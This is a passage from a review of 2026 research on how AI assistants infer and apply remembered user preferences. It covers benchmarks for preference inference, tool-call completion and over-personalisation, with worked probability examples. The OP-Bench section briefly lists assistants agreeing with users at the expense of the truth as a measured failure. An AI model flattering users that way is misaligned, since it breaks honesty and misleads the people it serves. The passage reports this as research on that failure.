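With the search, the score fell by 0.75 between a direct statement and reported experience, compared with only 0.18 with Mem0. The researchers credit Mem0's ability to gather evidence across sessions. However, Qwen3-235B wrote the answers in both conditions, while GPT-5 mini, which was better at reading implicit cues, wrote Mem0's notes. Some of the improvement may come from GPT-5 mini having already interpreted the cues.

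### Carrying a reason to a new subject

The remaining 300 preferences test whether an assistant can apply what it knows about a user to a subject the user has never discussed. RealPref calls these generalised preferences. Each follows from several other preferences that share a reason.

One user in RealPref eats street food and refuses fine dining, stays in quirky guesthouses instead of chain hotels, and experiments with theatrical makeup. The language model that generated the data inferred that she wants originality everywhere, and therefore that she dislikes formulaic blockbusters and prefers independent films. A tested model passes if it recommends independent films when she asks what to watch, even though the history contains only her other preferences.

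RealPref allows such deductions only when the new preference rests on the same reason as the old ones and belongs to a related area of life. If a user likes bullet points in work emails, an assistant may infer that they want a meeting summary in outline form, but not that they are impatient and would like blunt replies in casual chat. The film example is doubtful by this standard, because hotels and street food are not obviously related to cinema.

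Bayes' rule shows how uncertain the deduction is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three in ten people prefer independent films, and that these people are twice as likely as others to choose quirky hotels and twice as likely to choose street food. Treated as independent evidence, the two habits raise the odds to

$$\frac{3}{7} \times 2 \times 2 \approx 1.71$$

which is a probability of 63%, or less if the two habits tend to go together. The researchers checked by hand that each generalised preference follows reasonably from the originals, but a reasonable guess about a real person with these habits would still often be wrong. In RealPref, it is right by design.

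All the models did worse on generalised preferences than on the original ones. With a reminder, DeepSeek, Gemini, Llama and the Qwen models scored higher on generalised preferences than they had on the original ones without a reminder, so their main problem was probably that they rarely used preferences of any kind. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini also improved with the reminder, but still scored lower than they had on the original preferences without it. Since these two models already used preferences fairly often, their remaining gap is better evidence that the extra deduction is itself hard.

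The researchers tried only the reminder here. A similarity search would probably help less than it did with the gym, because a request for a film shares few words with a conversation about guesthouses.

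## Abbreviated requests: filling in what the user did not specify in a tool call

A user can quickly dismiss a bad suggestion in a chat, but an assistant that acts on a wrong guess may make an unwanted booking before the user can correct it. An assistant acts by writing a tool call, which names a function in another program and gives a value for each of its fields. If a user says "book me a table for tonight", the assistant might write `GetRestaurants(date="today", time="19:30", number_of_seats="2", price_range="cheap")`, although the user mentioned only the date.

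The assistant could ask about every missing field, but a user who has to answer four questions might as well have filled in a form. It could also copy values from earlier bookings, if there are any. Yoon, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling*, study the harder case in which the history has no value to copy. One of their users books a cheap restaurant, visits a free attraction and rents a compact car, then asks for a flight. The three earlier calls share no field with each other or with the flight booking, and the user never mentions money. An assistant that notices the pattern can still fill in economy class. (RealPref's generalised preferences require a similar step in conversation.)

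### Which preferences qualify

For their test, MPT, Yoon and colleagues accept a preference only if it meets three conditions:

1. It can appear as a value in several functions, so that an assistant can carry it from one to another.
2. Users differ on it, so that no single default suits everybody.
3. It persists across a user's sessions.

These conditions exclude fields that specify what the user wants done, such as a destination or date, because those change with every request. They keep fields that specify how to do it, such as price range or flight class. Five preferences qualified: low cost, high cost, a favourite celebrity (in films or music), energy-saving settings at home, and booking for one person. The researchers dropped a sixth, booking for groups, because a booking for two could mean a couple.

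For cost, the data meet the second condition only weakly. The cheap value is correct in 1,080 test requests and the expensive one in 113, so an assistant that always chose the cheap value would be right in about nine out of ten of these cases. It would still have to identify requests whose history gives no evidence about the missing field and leave that field empty, because MPT penalises any guess there.

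### Assembling users from old dialogues

Yoon and colleagues reviewed 23 existing dialogue datasets and used three. DuRecDial 2.0 contains conversations about films, music and restaurants, and records which ones belong to the same person. The researchers discarded 469 of these dialogues because they revealed the preference. They split the commands in HomeBench, a dataset for smart-home devices, into separate sessions. SGD, a set of dialogues about bookings and other services, doesn't identify its users, so they grouped dialogues whose tool calls indicated the same preference and treated each group as one person.

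They then mixed in unrelated sessions and, for some users, sessions that express the opposite preference. Of these merged histories, 46.9% contain competing calls. Supporting calls must outnumber competing ones, so the researchers threw out ties, such as two cheap bookings and two expensive ones, because they have no correct answer. The finished test has 459 histories, averaging 15 sessions each, and 4,695 requests.

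With this method, competing calls come with no explanation. A thrifty person might book an expensive hotel for an anniversary, and an assistant that noticed the occasion could discount that booking. In MPT, the expensive hotel comes from someone else's dialogue, so the assistant can do little except weigh it against the other calls.

Suppose a history contains a cheap restaurant, a free museum, a compact car and a five-star hotel, and the user now wants a flight. The count is three to one, so MPT's correct answer is economy class. Bayes' rule shows how confident an assistant should be. With invented numbers, say that users who prefer low cost choose the cheap option 80% of the time and users who prefer high cost choose it 20% of the time. Each cheap booking multiplies the odds of a low-cost preference by 4 and the expensive one divides them by 4. Starting from even odds, this gives

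$$4^3 \times \frac{1}{4} = 16,$$

or a probability of 94%. But many people have no consistent preference about cost and choose the cheap option about half the time. Against that alternative, the same four bookings give

$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.5}\right)^3 \times \frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 1.64,$$

or only 62%. MPT's majority rule settles which of two opposite preferences a user has. An assistant with real users must also consider that there may be no preference at all, and three bookings against one say little about that.

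### PREFINE: one hypothesis, checked against the history

MPT sorts requests by how much direct evidence the history contains for the missing value. In Recall requests, the value appears repeatedly; for example, the user has often flown economy. In Induction requests, it appears once, and the assistant has to look for support in other functions. In Transfer requests, it never appears.

Yoon and colleagues also propose a memory method, PREFINE, which keeps a single short description of the user's preferences. After each session, a language model goes through these steps:

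1. It proposes a hypothesis from the current description, the new session and the calls made in it.
2. In a separate prompt, it checks the hypothesis against all sessions so far. The hypothesis must have support in the evidence, be general enough to reuse, help with future choices and fit the order of events.
3. If the hypothesis fails, the model rewrites it using the criticism and checks it again, up to five times.
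4. If it passes, it replaces the old description.

In one example, the user rents a compact car and the model proposes "prefers compact cars". The check rejects this because it rests on one session and repeats a field value. The rewritten version, "prefers budget-friendly options", is consistent with the earlier sessions and passes. When the user later asks for a flight, the assistant can apply this preference even though the function it needs never appeared in the history.

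The check is sometimes lenient. In another example, the model accepted the hypothesis that the user is content with modest options after only one call, a search for films with an average rating of 6. The user's later bookings of a cheap restaurant and a compact car happened to support it.

The table shows F1 for requests such as "Book a flight for my trip", with no further conversation. F1 here compares the fields the model filled in with the correct ones. The scores are averages over GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and three smaller open models.

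| | Recall | Induction | Transfer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 49.2 | 39.2 | 17.5 | 35.3 |
| Similarity search | 31.4 | 30.4 | 15.2 | 25.7 |
| Mem0 | 40.8 | 37.3 | 15.7 | 31.3 |
| A-MEM | 64.0 | 55.6 | 13.4 | 44.3 |
| PREFINE | 77.6 | 71.7 | 32.3 | 60.6 |

A-MEM, which stores linked notes about individual exchanges, improved results greatly when there was a value to find but made them worse when there wasn't. It retrieves notes by their similarity to the request, so it tends to miss evidence from other topics. PREFINE was the only method that scored higher on Transfer than using the full history, though its score of 32.3 is still low.

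The check accounts for most of the improvement, and keeping a short description does not help by itself. On three of the models, F1 averaged 29.7 with the full history and 21.5 when the first hypothesis went straight into memory. Five rounds of rewriting lowered it to 13.4 without the check and raised it to 57.9 with the check.

The gain may not always come from having the right hypothesis. Yoon and colleagues read the final descriptions and found that 17% contradicted the user's preference. F1 on those histories was 52.1, lower than the 62.9 on the others but still above the overall average of 35.3 for models reading the full history. The requests differ between these groups, so the comparison is rough, but a wrong description should have lowered F1 more.

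PREFINE's lead also shrank in a test with seven new functions, such as booking a campsite, where choosing a tent site reflects a preference for low cost. With OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, PREFINE scored 66.7 and LangMem, a memory system that maintains a user profile, scored 66.0.

### What competing evidence does

To rank requests by difficulty, Yoon and colleagues count the supporting calls (*R*), competing calls (*C*) and unrelated calls (*U*) in a history and combine them into an interference score:

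$$I = \frac{4C + 0.25U}{R + 4C + 0.25U}$$

Suppose the user with three cheap bookings also made eight unrelated calls. Without the five-star hotel, the score is 2 / (3 + 2) = 0.4. With it, the score is (4 + 2) / (3 + 4 + 2), or about 0.67. Added on its own, the contradictory booking would raise the score more than all eight unrelated calls would, because it adds 4 to the numerator and denominator and they add only 2 in total.

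The researchers chose these weights, but the models' results are roughly consistent with them. When models read the full history, a 10-percentage-point rise in the share of competing calls was associated with a drop of about 23 points in F1 on the missing fields. The same rise in the share of unrelated calls was associated with a drop of only 1.4 points. Tests that lengthen a history with unrelated calls may therefore miss much of the difficulty of real histories, which comes from people being inconsistent.

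Every method did worse on histories with competing calls, where the user's past choices conflict. When these users requested a new kind of booking (Transfer), PREFINE scored 17.4, the full history 12.3 and A-MEM 8.6, so even the best method seldom completed the booking correctly.

### Preferences that appear, drift and vanish

MPT assumes that a user's preferences stay the same, whereas *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes them during the test. Its 56 invented users, modelled on customers of online delivery and travel services, give an assistant 819 tasks to carry out with 66 tools. Each user has 10 to 20 tasks in chronological order, with new conversations, searches and purchases between them.

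Over this period, an average user gains 36 preferences, loses 7.5 and modifies 4.8. One user who likes fruit tea decides that most flavours have become too sweet and now wants only watermelon. Other preferences lapse without any visible sign, as when a pregnancy ends and the user no longer needs the diet that went with it. About 20% of the recorded behaviour is misleading, for example because the user placed an order for somebody else. More than 90% of preferences belong to only one user, so a population prior helps less than it could in MPT.

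Each model attempted every task four times. The table shows the average success rate for four of the strongest models. These models either read the full history, kept a summary that they rewrote as new events arrived, or searched the records for passages similar to the request.

| | Full history | Rewritten summary | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.3% | 45.4% | 43.0% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 47.4% | 42.8% | 33.9% |
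| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47.2% | 44.9% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5 | 44.1% | 42.1% | 41.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in all four attempts on only 33.7% of tasks, so a user who gave it the same errand every week could not rely on it, even though it would often get it right.

One task shows why search does badly. A user asks for a bowl of Cantonese sweet soup, delivered to her home. She loves durian and orders only from shops rated 4.3 or higher, but she mentions neither preference in her request. Two shops sell the same durian soup, one rated 5.0 and the other 4.0. When the assistant relied on search, it found conversations about durian but nothing about ratings, and it ordered from the shop rated 4.0. When given the full history or a summary instead, it chose the shop rated 5.0.

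Chen and colleagues also gave the models each user's true preferences. The Claude models then averaged 51.2% and the DeepSeek models 52.7%, so inference was far from the only obstacle. In CUPID, most models given the true preferences wrote nearly perfect answers. But an outline for a proof has to satisfy one preference, while an order may have to satisfy seven criteria at once, and a single mistake fails the whole task. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the models also tended to pick popular or highly rated items instead of what the user would have wanted. They did even worse when they had to find out a missing detail, for example by asking.

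### Calls that work but don't suit the user

A test that checks only whether the assistant completed the task would count a soup order from the wrong shop as a success. *UserToolBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference between completing a task and completing it the way the user would want. Its ten user profiles come from real interaction records, with personal details removed, and language models wrote requests to fit each profile. The tested model sees the user's history but not the profile.

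DeepSeek V4 Pro completed 72.6% of tasks in some valid way, but its calls matched the ones chosen for that user in only 42.5% of tasks. The best model, Z.ai's GLM-5, matched 49.4%. The matching score is somewhat too harsh, because most tasks have only one correct answer on file and an equally suitable alternative counts as wrong. However, when Yin and colleagues examined the mismatches, they found that few were slight deviations and most involved missing calls, wrong tools or ignored constraints.

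Being good at using tools did not guarantee that a model could handle missing details. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 58.0% on tasks that needed one tool, but only 19.5% on tasks with missing information, where it had to either infer the detail or recognise that it couldn't. A longer history didn't reliably help. Qwen's score fell from 45.9% in the first third of the history to 28.6% in the last, while that of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 30.4% to 45.2%.

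### Choosing a tool by counting

Before it fills in any fields, an assistant may have to choose between several tools that do the same job. If six apps can deliver a cappuccino, "order me a cappuccino" doesn't indicate which one the user prefers. *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (Gan, Tang and Liu, 2026) distinguishes such requests from those that name the tool, such as "order me a cappuccino from HouseBrew". The assistant must rely on the user's past choices to settle the first kind, but when the user names a tool, it should use that tool even if the user usually picks another.

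Their system handles the two separately. A language model first identifies the subject of the request, which narrows the choice to six tools. A small program on the user's device then picks one of the six based on the record of past choices. Finally, the language model checks whether the request names a tool. If it does, that tool replaces the program's choice.

The simplest version of the program picks the tool with the highest success rate, the number of times the user accepted it divided by the number of times the assistant tried it. This can get stuck. If the user rejects an app once, because they wanted a change that day, the assistant may never try it again. The better version is a bandit algorithm, a standard method for balancing known successes against untested options. It gives each tool *k* the score

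$$s_k = \theta_k^{\top}\phi + \alpha\sqrt{\phi^{\top}A_k^{-1}\phi}$$

and picks the highest. Here *φ* is a list of numbers that encodes the request and the tool, and *θ<sub>k</sub>* contains weights learned from the user's reactions, so the first term estimates how likely the tool is to suit. *A<sub>k</sub>* summarises the cases in which the assistant has already tried the tool. The second term is large for tools with few trials and shrinks as trials accumulate, and *α* sets how much this bonus counts.

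Gan and colleagues tested these methods with 60 tools and 50 invented users. Each user made 500 requests, about a tenth of which named a tool. Some users always wanted the same tool for a given subject. Others had mixed habits, and for them the researchers drew the correct tool at random, weighted by how often the user favoured each one, so no method could come close to 100% for these users. The table shows accuracy on new requests with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the language model.

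| | Always the same tool | Mixed habits |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, no history | 24.3% | 24.8% |
| Language model, shown success counts | 64.8% | 38.6% |
| Language model, shown the bandit's preferences | 53.1% | 35.0% |
| Bandit alone | 81.0% | 40.3% |
| Bandit, unless the request names a tool | 86.9% | 47.3% |

The language model did worse than the bandit even when it had the bandit's figures. To find out why, the researchers gave Qwen3-30B the figures as percentages, raw counts or verbal grades, and in one version told it to choose the top-ranked tool unless the request named another. When the request named no tool, it still chose a different tool 61–87% of the time. It was right in 41–46% of cases when it followed the ranking and in 12–17% when it didn't. Simple statistics work better here because the preference is already known, and a short program can always pick the largest number.

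The counting approach depends on feedback, which real users often don't give. In the main experiment, the program was told after every choice whether it was right. In another test, with Qwen3-30B and mixed habits, accuracy fell from 45.6% to 42.8% when half the feedback was missing, and to 37.4% when a fifth of it was wrong. When users' habits changed halfway through, the bandit's accuracy recovered to 41.6%, while accuracy with simple success rates fell from 42.2% to 29.6% because the rates still included old choices.

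The advantage also disappears when the request describes what the tool must be able to do. When every request that didn't name a tool included such a description, the language model reached 93.4% without any history, and the bandit system reached only 62.5%. The bandit system also keeps separate records for each subject and tool, so it couldn't use a year of choosing cheap restaurants and compact cars to infer what the user wants in a flight.

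## When an inferred preference should not be used: RPEval and the bias toward applying

A user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks an assistant for something to fall asleep to, and the assistant recommends fast tracks. It has remembered the preference correctly, but most people don't fall asleep to a strong beat. Feng and colleagues use this example of over-personalisation to introduce RPEval, a test they released in January 2026. Unlike PrefEval, RPEval also includes preferences that the model should not apply.

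### Ignore, support or dominate

RPEval pairs a preference with a request and labels the pair by how much the preference should affect the answer. Suppose a user asks where to eat on a public holiday. If the assistant knows that the user eats fast food on working days, it should ignore that preference. If the user likes spicy food, the preference should support the answer, so the assistant can include a few spicy options among others. If the user is vegetarian, the preference should dominate, and every suggestion has to suit a vegetarian.

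Feng and colleagues wrote the requests before the preferences, so the requests could not hint at them:

1. They described 20 everyday scenarios, which GPT-4.1 extended to 100. Each combines an activity with a reason for it, such as a family trip meant to bring everyone closer.
2. GPT-4.1 wrote about 800 short requests to fit the scenarios.
3. For each request and each label, GPT-4.1 invented preferences that would deserve that label. For the family trip, a love of horror films is one to ignore.
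4. GPT-4.1 revised and graded the resulting 15,000 pairs, and the researchers kept the 8,000 or so that got full marks.

Two people then labelled about 1,000 pairs without seeing GPT-4.1's labels, and both agreed with it on 92% of them. Another 4% were kept because annotators who had disagreed with GPT-4.1 changed their minds after reading its reasoning. The researchers discarded the rest. All 953 pairs in the final test therefore have the label that GPT-4.1 gave them. The test also leaves out the most debatable cases, so requests from real users will often be harder to label.

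For written answers, GPT-4.1 also scores five types of error from 0 to 5. Its scores agreed well with human scores (0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement). The examples are from the models' actual answers.

| Error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Filter bubble | Every suggestion fits the preference, though general ones were wanted | A parent who likes protein asks for vegetable dishes for a child and gets chicken rolls and beef salad |
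| Redundant information | The answer mixes personal and general suggestions when the user wanted only one kind | A packing list for camping with a dog includes stylish bowls and a small vase, because the user likes elegant tableware |
| Under-personalisation | The answer ignores a preference that matters | A user who dislikes films over two hours gets three that are longer |
| Low feasibility | The preference makes the advice impractical | A user who likes challenging routes asks for a family drive and gets three kilometres of gravel and a stream trek |
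| Verbose generation | The answer keeps bringing up the preference | Good advice on calm crafts for a child begins and ends with the parent's taste for competitive video games |

### Do abler models do worse?

The table shows how often people and models chose the right label for a single, plainly stated preference. The models were prompted to decide whether and how to use the preference.

| | Ignore | Support | Dominate |
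|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |

Random guessing would get a third of the labels right, and only DeepSeek-V3 did better than that on preferences that should be ignored. When a request came with several preferences, people labelled all of them correctly 73% of the time, while no model did so more than 6% of the time.

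Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, perhaps because they attend more closely to everything in the prompt. The three larger models fit this claim, but Qwen2.5-7B, by far the smallest, did worst. It seems to have labelled nearly everything as support.

The results for written answers support the claim better. With a plain prompt, Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest model, correctly ignored the preference in 46% of its answers, compared with 2–7% for the others, even though it was the worst at recognising an irrelevant preference. This may be because it uses preferences less in general when it writes. Four models from three developers are also too few to separate the effect of ability from that of other differences between the models.

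A case study suggests how an irrelevant preference gets into an answer. A user who enjoys lively gatherings at home asks what to give a moody cat for Valentine's Day. Words such as "reunion" and "lively" had almost no chance of appearing in the answer when the prompt left out the user's preference. Adding the preference made them much more likely, and the suggestions drifted towards a party.

### What the user did not say

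To decide when a preference applies, Feng and colleagues borrow from Rational Speech Acts, a theory that the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman published in 2012. It turns Grice's idea of cooperative conversation into probabilities. For each thing a speaker might mean, the listener asks how likely the speaker would have been to choose those words. For an assistant with a memory, this gives

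$$P(\text{intent} \mid \text{memory}, \text{request}) \propto P(\text{request} \mid \text{intent}, \text{memory}) \times P(\text{intent} \mid \text{memory})$$

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The assistant multiplies the two terms for each possible intent, then scales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers for the bedtime request, that the assistant estimates from its memory a 70% chance that the user wants a strong rhythm and a 30% chance that they want something calm. The user asks for "something to fall asleep to" and doesn't mention rhythm. Someone who wanted a strong rhythm at bedtime would know that this is unusual and would probably say so, so they would leave it out only 20% of the time. Someone who wanted calm music would leave it out 90% of the time. Multiplying gives 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for a strong rhythm and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for calm, so the probability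 of a strong rhythm falls from 70% to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.27), or about 34%.

Now suppose the same user asks for "something to run to". This request already implies a strong rhythm, so a user who wants one doesn't mention it 90% of the time, while a user who wants calm music fails to say so only 20% of the time. The products are 0.63 and 0.06, and the probability that the user wants a strong rhythm rises to 91%. The user mentioned rhythm in neither request, but the omission is evidence against wanting a strong rhythm at bedtime and for wanting one on a run. An assistant that only checks whether the preference and the request are both about music will treat both requests the same way.

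The result depends on what users expect the assistant to know. If this user falls asleep to techno and mentioned it last month, they may see no need to repeat it. Suppose they would leave it out 80% of the time instead of 20%. The probability of a strong rhythm is then 67%, so fast tracks are the better guess. The formula allows for this because its first term depends on the memory as well as the intent, but the assistant still has to estimate how much the user expects it to remember.

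### Two rankings instead of probabilities

Language models can't easily estimate such probabilities, so Feng and colleagues' method, RP-Reasoner, uses rankings instead. The model first predicts what the user would ideally have written if they wanted the assistant to ignore the preference, use it as support, or let it dominate. It ranks these three hypothetical requests by how closely each matches the actual one. In a separate prompt, it ranks the three options by how likely a user with this preference would be to want each. The method adds each option's two ranks and picks the option with the lowest total, breaking ties at random. The model then writes an answer with that option's label in its prompt.

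Ranks don't measure how strong the evidence is. In the bedtime example, the first ranking would put calm music ahead and the second would put a strong rhythm ahead. Each option's ranks would add up to 3, so the method would choose between them at random, even though the probabilities favour calm music by about two to one. In practice, the second prompt also includes the request, so the model can take bedtime into account. That probably helps, but it departs from the formula, whose second term should not depend on the request.

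The method still made a large difference. The table shows how often the models correctly labelled preferences to ignore, first with only a reminder that some may not apply and then with RP-Reasoner.

| | Stated, reminder | Stated, RP-Reasoner | Implied, reminder | Implied, RP-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 66% | 16% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 70% | 48% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 70% | 24% | 70% |
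| GPT-5 | 12% | 50% | 12% | 54% |

The gains from RP-Reasoner have limits. Qwen2.5-7B became worse at recognising stated preferences that should support an answer (from 84% to 52%). When a request came with several implied preferences, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 did about as well by reasoning step by step without it. When a written answer had to use some stated preferences and ignore others, no model handled all of them correctly more than 4% of the time, even with RP-Reasoner.

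Feng and colleagues also tested RP-Reasoner on failures from a large commercial assistant and report that it resolved about 80% of them. It handled every preference correctly in 73% of these cases, but an ordinary prompt already did so in 48%, so the improvement is smaller than the 80% suggests. The reminder that some preferences may not apply lowered the figure to 13%.

### Jokes in a letter to the bank

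A preference can also be out of place because someone other than the user will read the result. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) had models write formal messages for ten invented users to recipients such as a bank, a court clerk or a tax agent. Each user's memory contained about 150 entries, including five preferences about how the assistant writes, such as a humorous tone, emojis or a nickname. Three of the paper's authors served as annotators and had to agree on whether each preference suited each message.

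One loan application in the results addresses the bank's loan officer as "Financial Wizard". A letter to a tenant screening company compares the applicant's rental history to a salad bar at a doughnut convention. The table shows how often five of the ten models used preferences that didn't suit the message, and how often they used ones that did.

| | Unsuitable preferences used | Suitable preferences used |
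|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 87.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 87.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.5% | 49.8% |

Mistral 7B, the smallest model, made the fewest unsuitable choices only because it used fewer preferences of any kind. Yoon and colleagues conclude that models use more or fewer preferences overall, without distinguishing suitable ones from unsuitable ones. Mistral and Gemini 3 Pro fit that description. But the four larger models used suitable preferences about equally often, while Gemini used unsuitable ones twice as often as GPT-5.2. Some models are evidently more selective than others, and the more selective models aren't always the less capable ones.

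Turning on step-by-step reasoning made two models use more preferences, both suitable and unsuitable. An instruction to include only preferences that suit the task worked much better, cutting unsuitable choices from 86.5% to 12.8% for Gemini and from 41.0% to 21.5% for GPT-5.2, while suitable choices fell by less than four points. Gemini could therefore usually identify unsuitable preferences, such as jokes in a loan application, but it didn't leave them out until the prompt instructed it to.

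### Knowing, deciding and writing

*Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) looked for the point where personalization goes wrong. It used BenchPreS and both the stated and implied versions of RPEval. It merged RPEval's "support" and "dominate" labels into "apply", with "suppress" as the other label.

When asked only to label the preferences in BenchPreS, Google's Gemma-4-31B rejected 99% of those that were out of place. When asked only to write the message, it used them heavily. A model judge rated the leakage, meaning how strongly unsuitable preferences showed in the text, at 9.44 on a scale from 1 (none) to 10. One figure is a share of preferences and the other is a severity score, but that difference is not enough to explain so large a contrast.

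The model might fail to recognize that a preference is out of place once it has to write a response. It might recognize this and still decide to apply the preference. Or it might decide not to apply the preference but do so anyway while writing.

To test the first possibility, Jang and colleagues used linear probes. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, and a linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of those numbers. They trained probes to predict from the numbers at the end of each preference whether it belonged in the answer. Probes trained while a model was only judging preferences also worked when it was about to write an answer. Given one suitable and one unsuitable preference, they usually scored the suitable one higher at least 80% of the time in the model's middle and later layers, compared with 50% by chance. With shuffled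 labels, their accuracy fell to chance.

The information is therefore still there when the model writes. That doesn't prove the model uses it, and the probes' confidence poorly predicted whether the model would handle a preference correctly.

To separate errors in deciding from errors in writing, the researchers then had four models label every preference and write the answer in the same response. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model more often chose the wrong label and followed it than chose the right label and disregarded it. Models also labeled preferences differently when they had to write an answer afterwards. On BenchPreS, the smallest model, Ministral-3-8B, rejected 84% of unsuitable preferences when it only had to judge them, but 19% when it also had to answer.

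Gemma, by contrast, still rejected 90% of unsuitable preferences, and writing down a label first cut its leakage from 9.44 to 1.83. This suggests that Gemma hardly assesses each preference when it responds without labeling first.

### A shifted cutoff

There are two ways in which the need to write an answer could spoil a model's labels. It could make the model less able to tell suitable preferences from unsuitable ones, which is a loss of sensitivity. Or it could make the model readier to say "apply" to everything, which is a bias. Jang and colleagues distinguish the two with a method from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgements. A language model gives a probability to each word it might write next, so the researchers could read off a decision score at the moment it chose a label:

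$$s = \log p(\text{apply}) - \log p(\text{suppress})$$

The model leans towards "apply" when *s* is above 0 and towards "suppress" when it is below.

Suppose suitable preferences score +3 on average and unsuitable ones −3 when the model only judges them. If having to write an answer raises both by 4, the averages become +7 and +1. The model now applies most of the unsuitable preferences, but the two groups are still 6 points apart. This is pure bias, and subtracting 4 from every score would undo it. If the averages had instead moved to +0.5 and −0.5, the model would have lost sensitivity, and subtracting a constant from every score could not restore it.

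The researchers compared three prompts that all asked for labels. The first asked for nothing else, the second asked the model to then write "Task completed.", and the third asked it to then answer the user. The researchers read the scores before the model wrote anything further, so only the prospect of writing could affect the scores. They also filled in the correct labels for earlier preferences so that one mistake could not lead to another.

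Scores rose for every model and dataset when the model was about to answer, but not when it was about to write the fixed sentence. On BenchPreS, the average rise ranged from 1.26 to 5.17. Each point multiplies the odds of "apply" by about 2.7, so Gemma's rise of 5.17 multiplied them by about 175.

Sensitivity, measured as the chance that a randomly chosen suitable preference scores higher than a randomly chosen unsuitable one, changed little. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the change was within the margin the researchers had set for noise. But sensitivity fell in nine of the 12, and the margins were as wide as 12 percentage points, so there may also be a small real loss.

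### Subtracting one number

If the problem is mostly bias, a simple correction should work. Jang and colleagues measured the average shift on a fifth of the data and subtracted it from the model's score each time the model chose a label. The model then wrote its answer as usual. On BenchPreS, this raised the share of unsuitable preferences that Ministral-3-8B rejected from 15% to 71%, and Gemma's share from 86% to 95%.

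The models improved less on RPEval's stated preferences. They rejected up to 15 percentage points more of the preferences that were out of place, but also up to 5 percentage points more of those they should have used. Leakage fell by less than half a point on the ten-point scale, and Gemma didn't improve at all.

The size of the shift also varies widely. Gemma's was 5.17 on BenchPreS and 0.30 on RPEval's stated preferences, so applying the shift measured on formal letters to everyday requests would make Gemma far too reluctant to use preferences. In practice, an assistant would need to know which kind of request it was handling. The correction also requires labelled examples and access to the model's probabilities.

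Another remedy is to split the task into two calls. The model labels the preferences in the first call, then receives those labels in the second and writes the answer. On BenchPreS, this reduced leakage from 9.0–9.5 to 1.1–3.3. More reasoning within a single call does not seem to have the same effect. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had a leakage score of 8.04 with little reasoning and 8.06 with a lot.

### When the preference is only implied

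Gemma's 99% is for preferences stated outright in the prompt. In the implied version of RPEval, the model must infer the preference from earlier conversations before judging whether it applies. Even when they only had to judge whether a preference applied, the four models rejected 66–75% of the out-of-place preferences that were implied, compared with 74–81% of those stated in the same dataset. They also recognised fewer of the preferences that did apply (74–83% when implied, 80–98% when stated).

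The table shows the share of out-of-place implied preferences that each model rejected. The first column comes from a separate run, so small differences between it and the other columns mean little.

| | Judging only | Judging, then answering | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 68% | 46% | 61% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 66% | 66% | 77% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 75% | 69% | 73% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 74% | 60% | 64% |

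The shift towards "apply" appears here too. It adds between 0.54 and 1.45 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 1.7 to 4.3. Correcting for the shift helps every model but can't fix errors of judgement, and the four models still accept between 23% and 39% of the preferences they should reject.

Separate calls also helped less, with leakage of 4.9–6.2 compared with 6.2–7.3 when the models simply answered. Both Ministral models did better when they labelled the preferences and answered in a single call. Implied cues only partly explain the smaller benefit, because leakage with separate calls was also 4.5–5.2 for RPEval's stated preferences. RPEval's everyday requests seem to be harder to judge than BenchPreS's formal letters, where a joke is obviously wrong.

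### Keeping irrelevant notes out of the prompt

An assistant can't misuse an irrelevant preference it never sees, but most memory systems retrieve notes that resemble the request, which is a poor test of whether a preference applies. When Feng and colleagues used a similarity score to label RPEval's preferences, it was right 36% of the time, about the same as guessing. For example, a liking for strong rhythm resembles a request for sleep music because both are about music, but the preference shouldn't be applied to that request.

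In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) tested how memory systems affect an assistant's answers. They count three things as over-personalisation: bringing up irrelevant facts about the user, agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth, and giving much the same answer to different questions. Adding a memory system lowered the models' scores by 26–61%. Some drop was inevitable, because an assistant without memory can rarely over-personalise, but its size varied by system. On questions unrelated to anything in the user's history, GPT-4o mini scored 99.9 out of 100 for avoiding needless personal references when it had no memory. It scored 77.6 with a simple search over past conversations and 38.0 with MemU, a more elaborate system that summarises and organises them.

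Hu and colleagues found that these systems usually return some notes even when none are relevant. The models then gave the notes more than twice as much attention as the user's question, after adjusting for length. Allowing the systems to return nothing would help with unrelated questions, but not with the sleep music example, where the note looks relevant.

A preference can also become more or less useful when the situation changes, even if the request is worded the same way. In *PairPref*, Lu and colleagues keep the preference and the request the same and change only the situation. A search that compares notes only with the request would return the same note in both situations.

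### How sure an assistant should be

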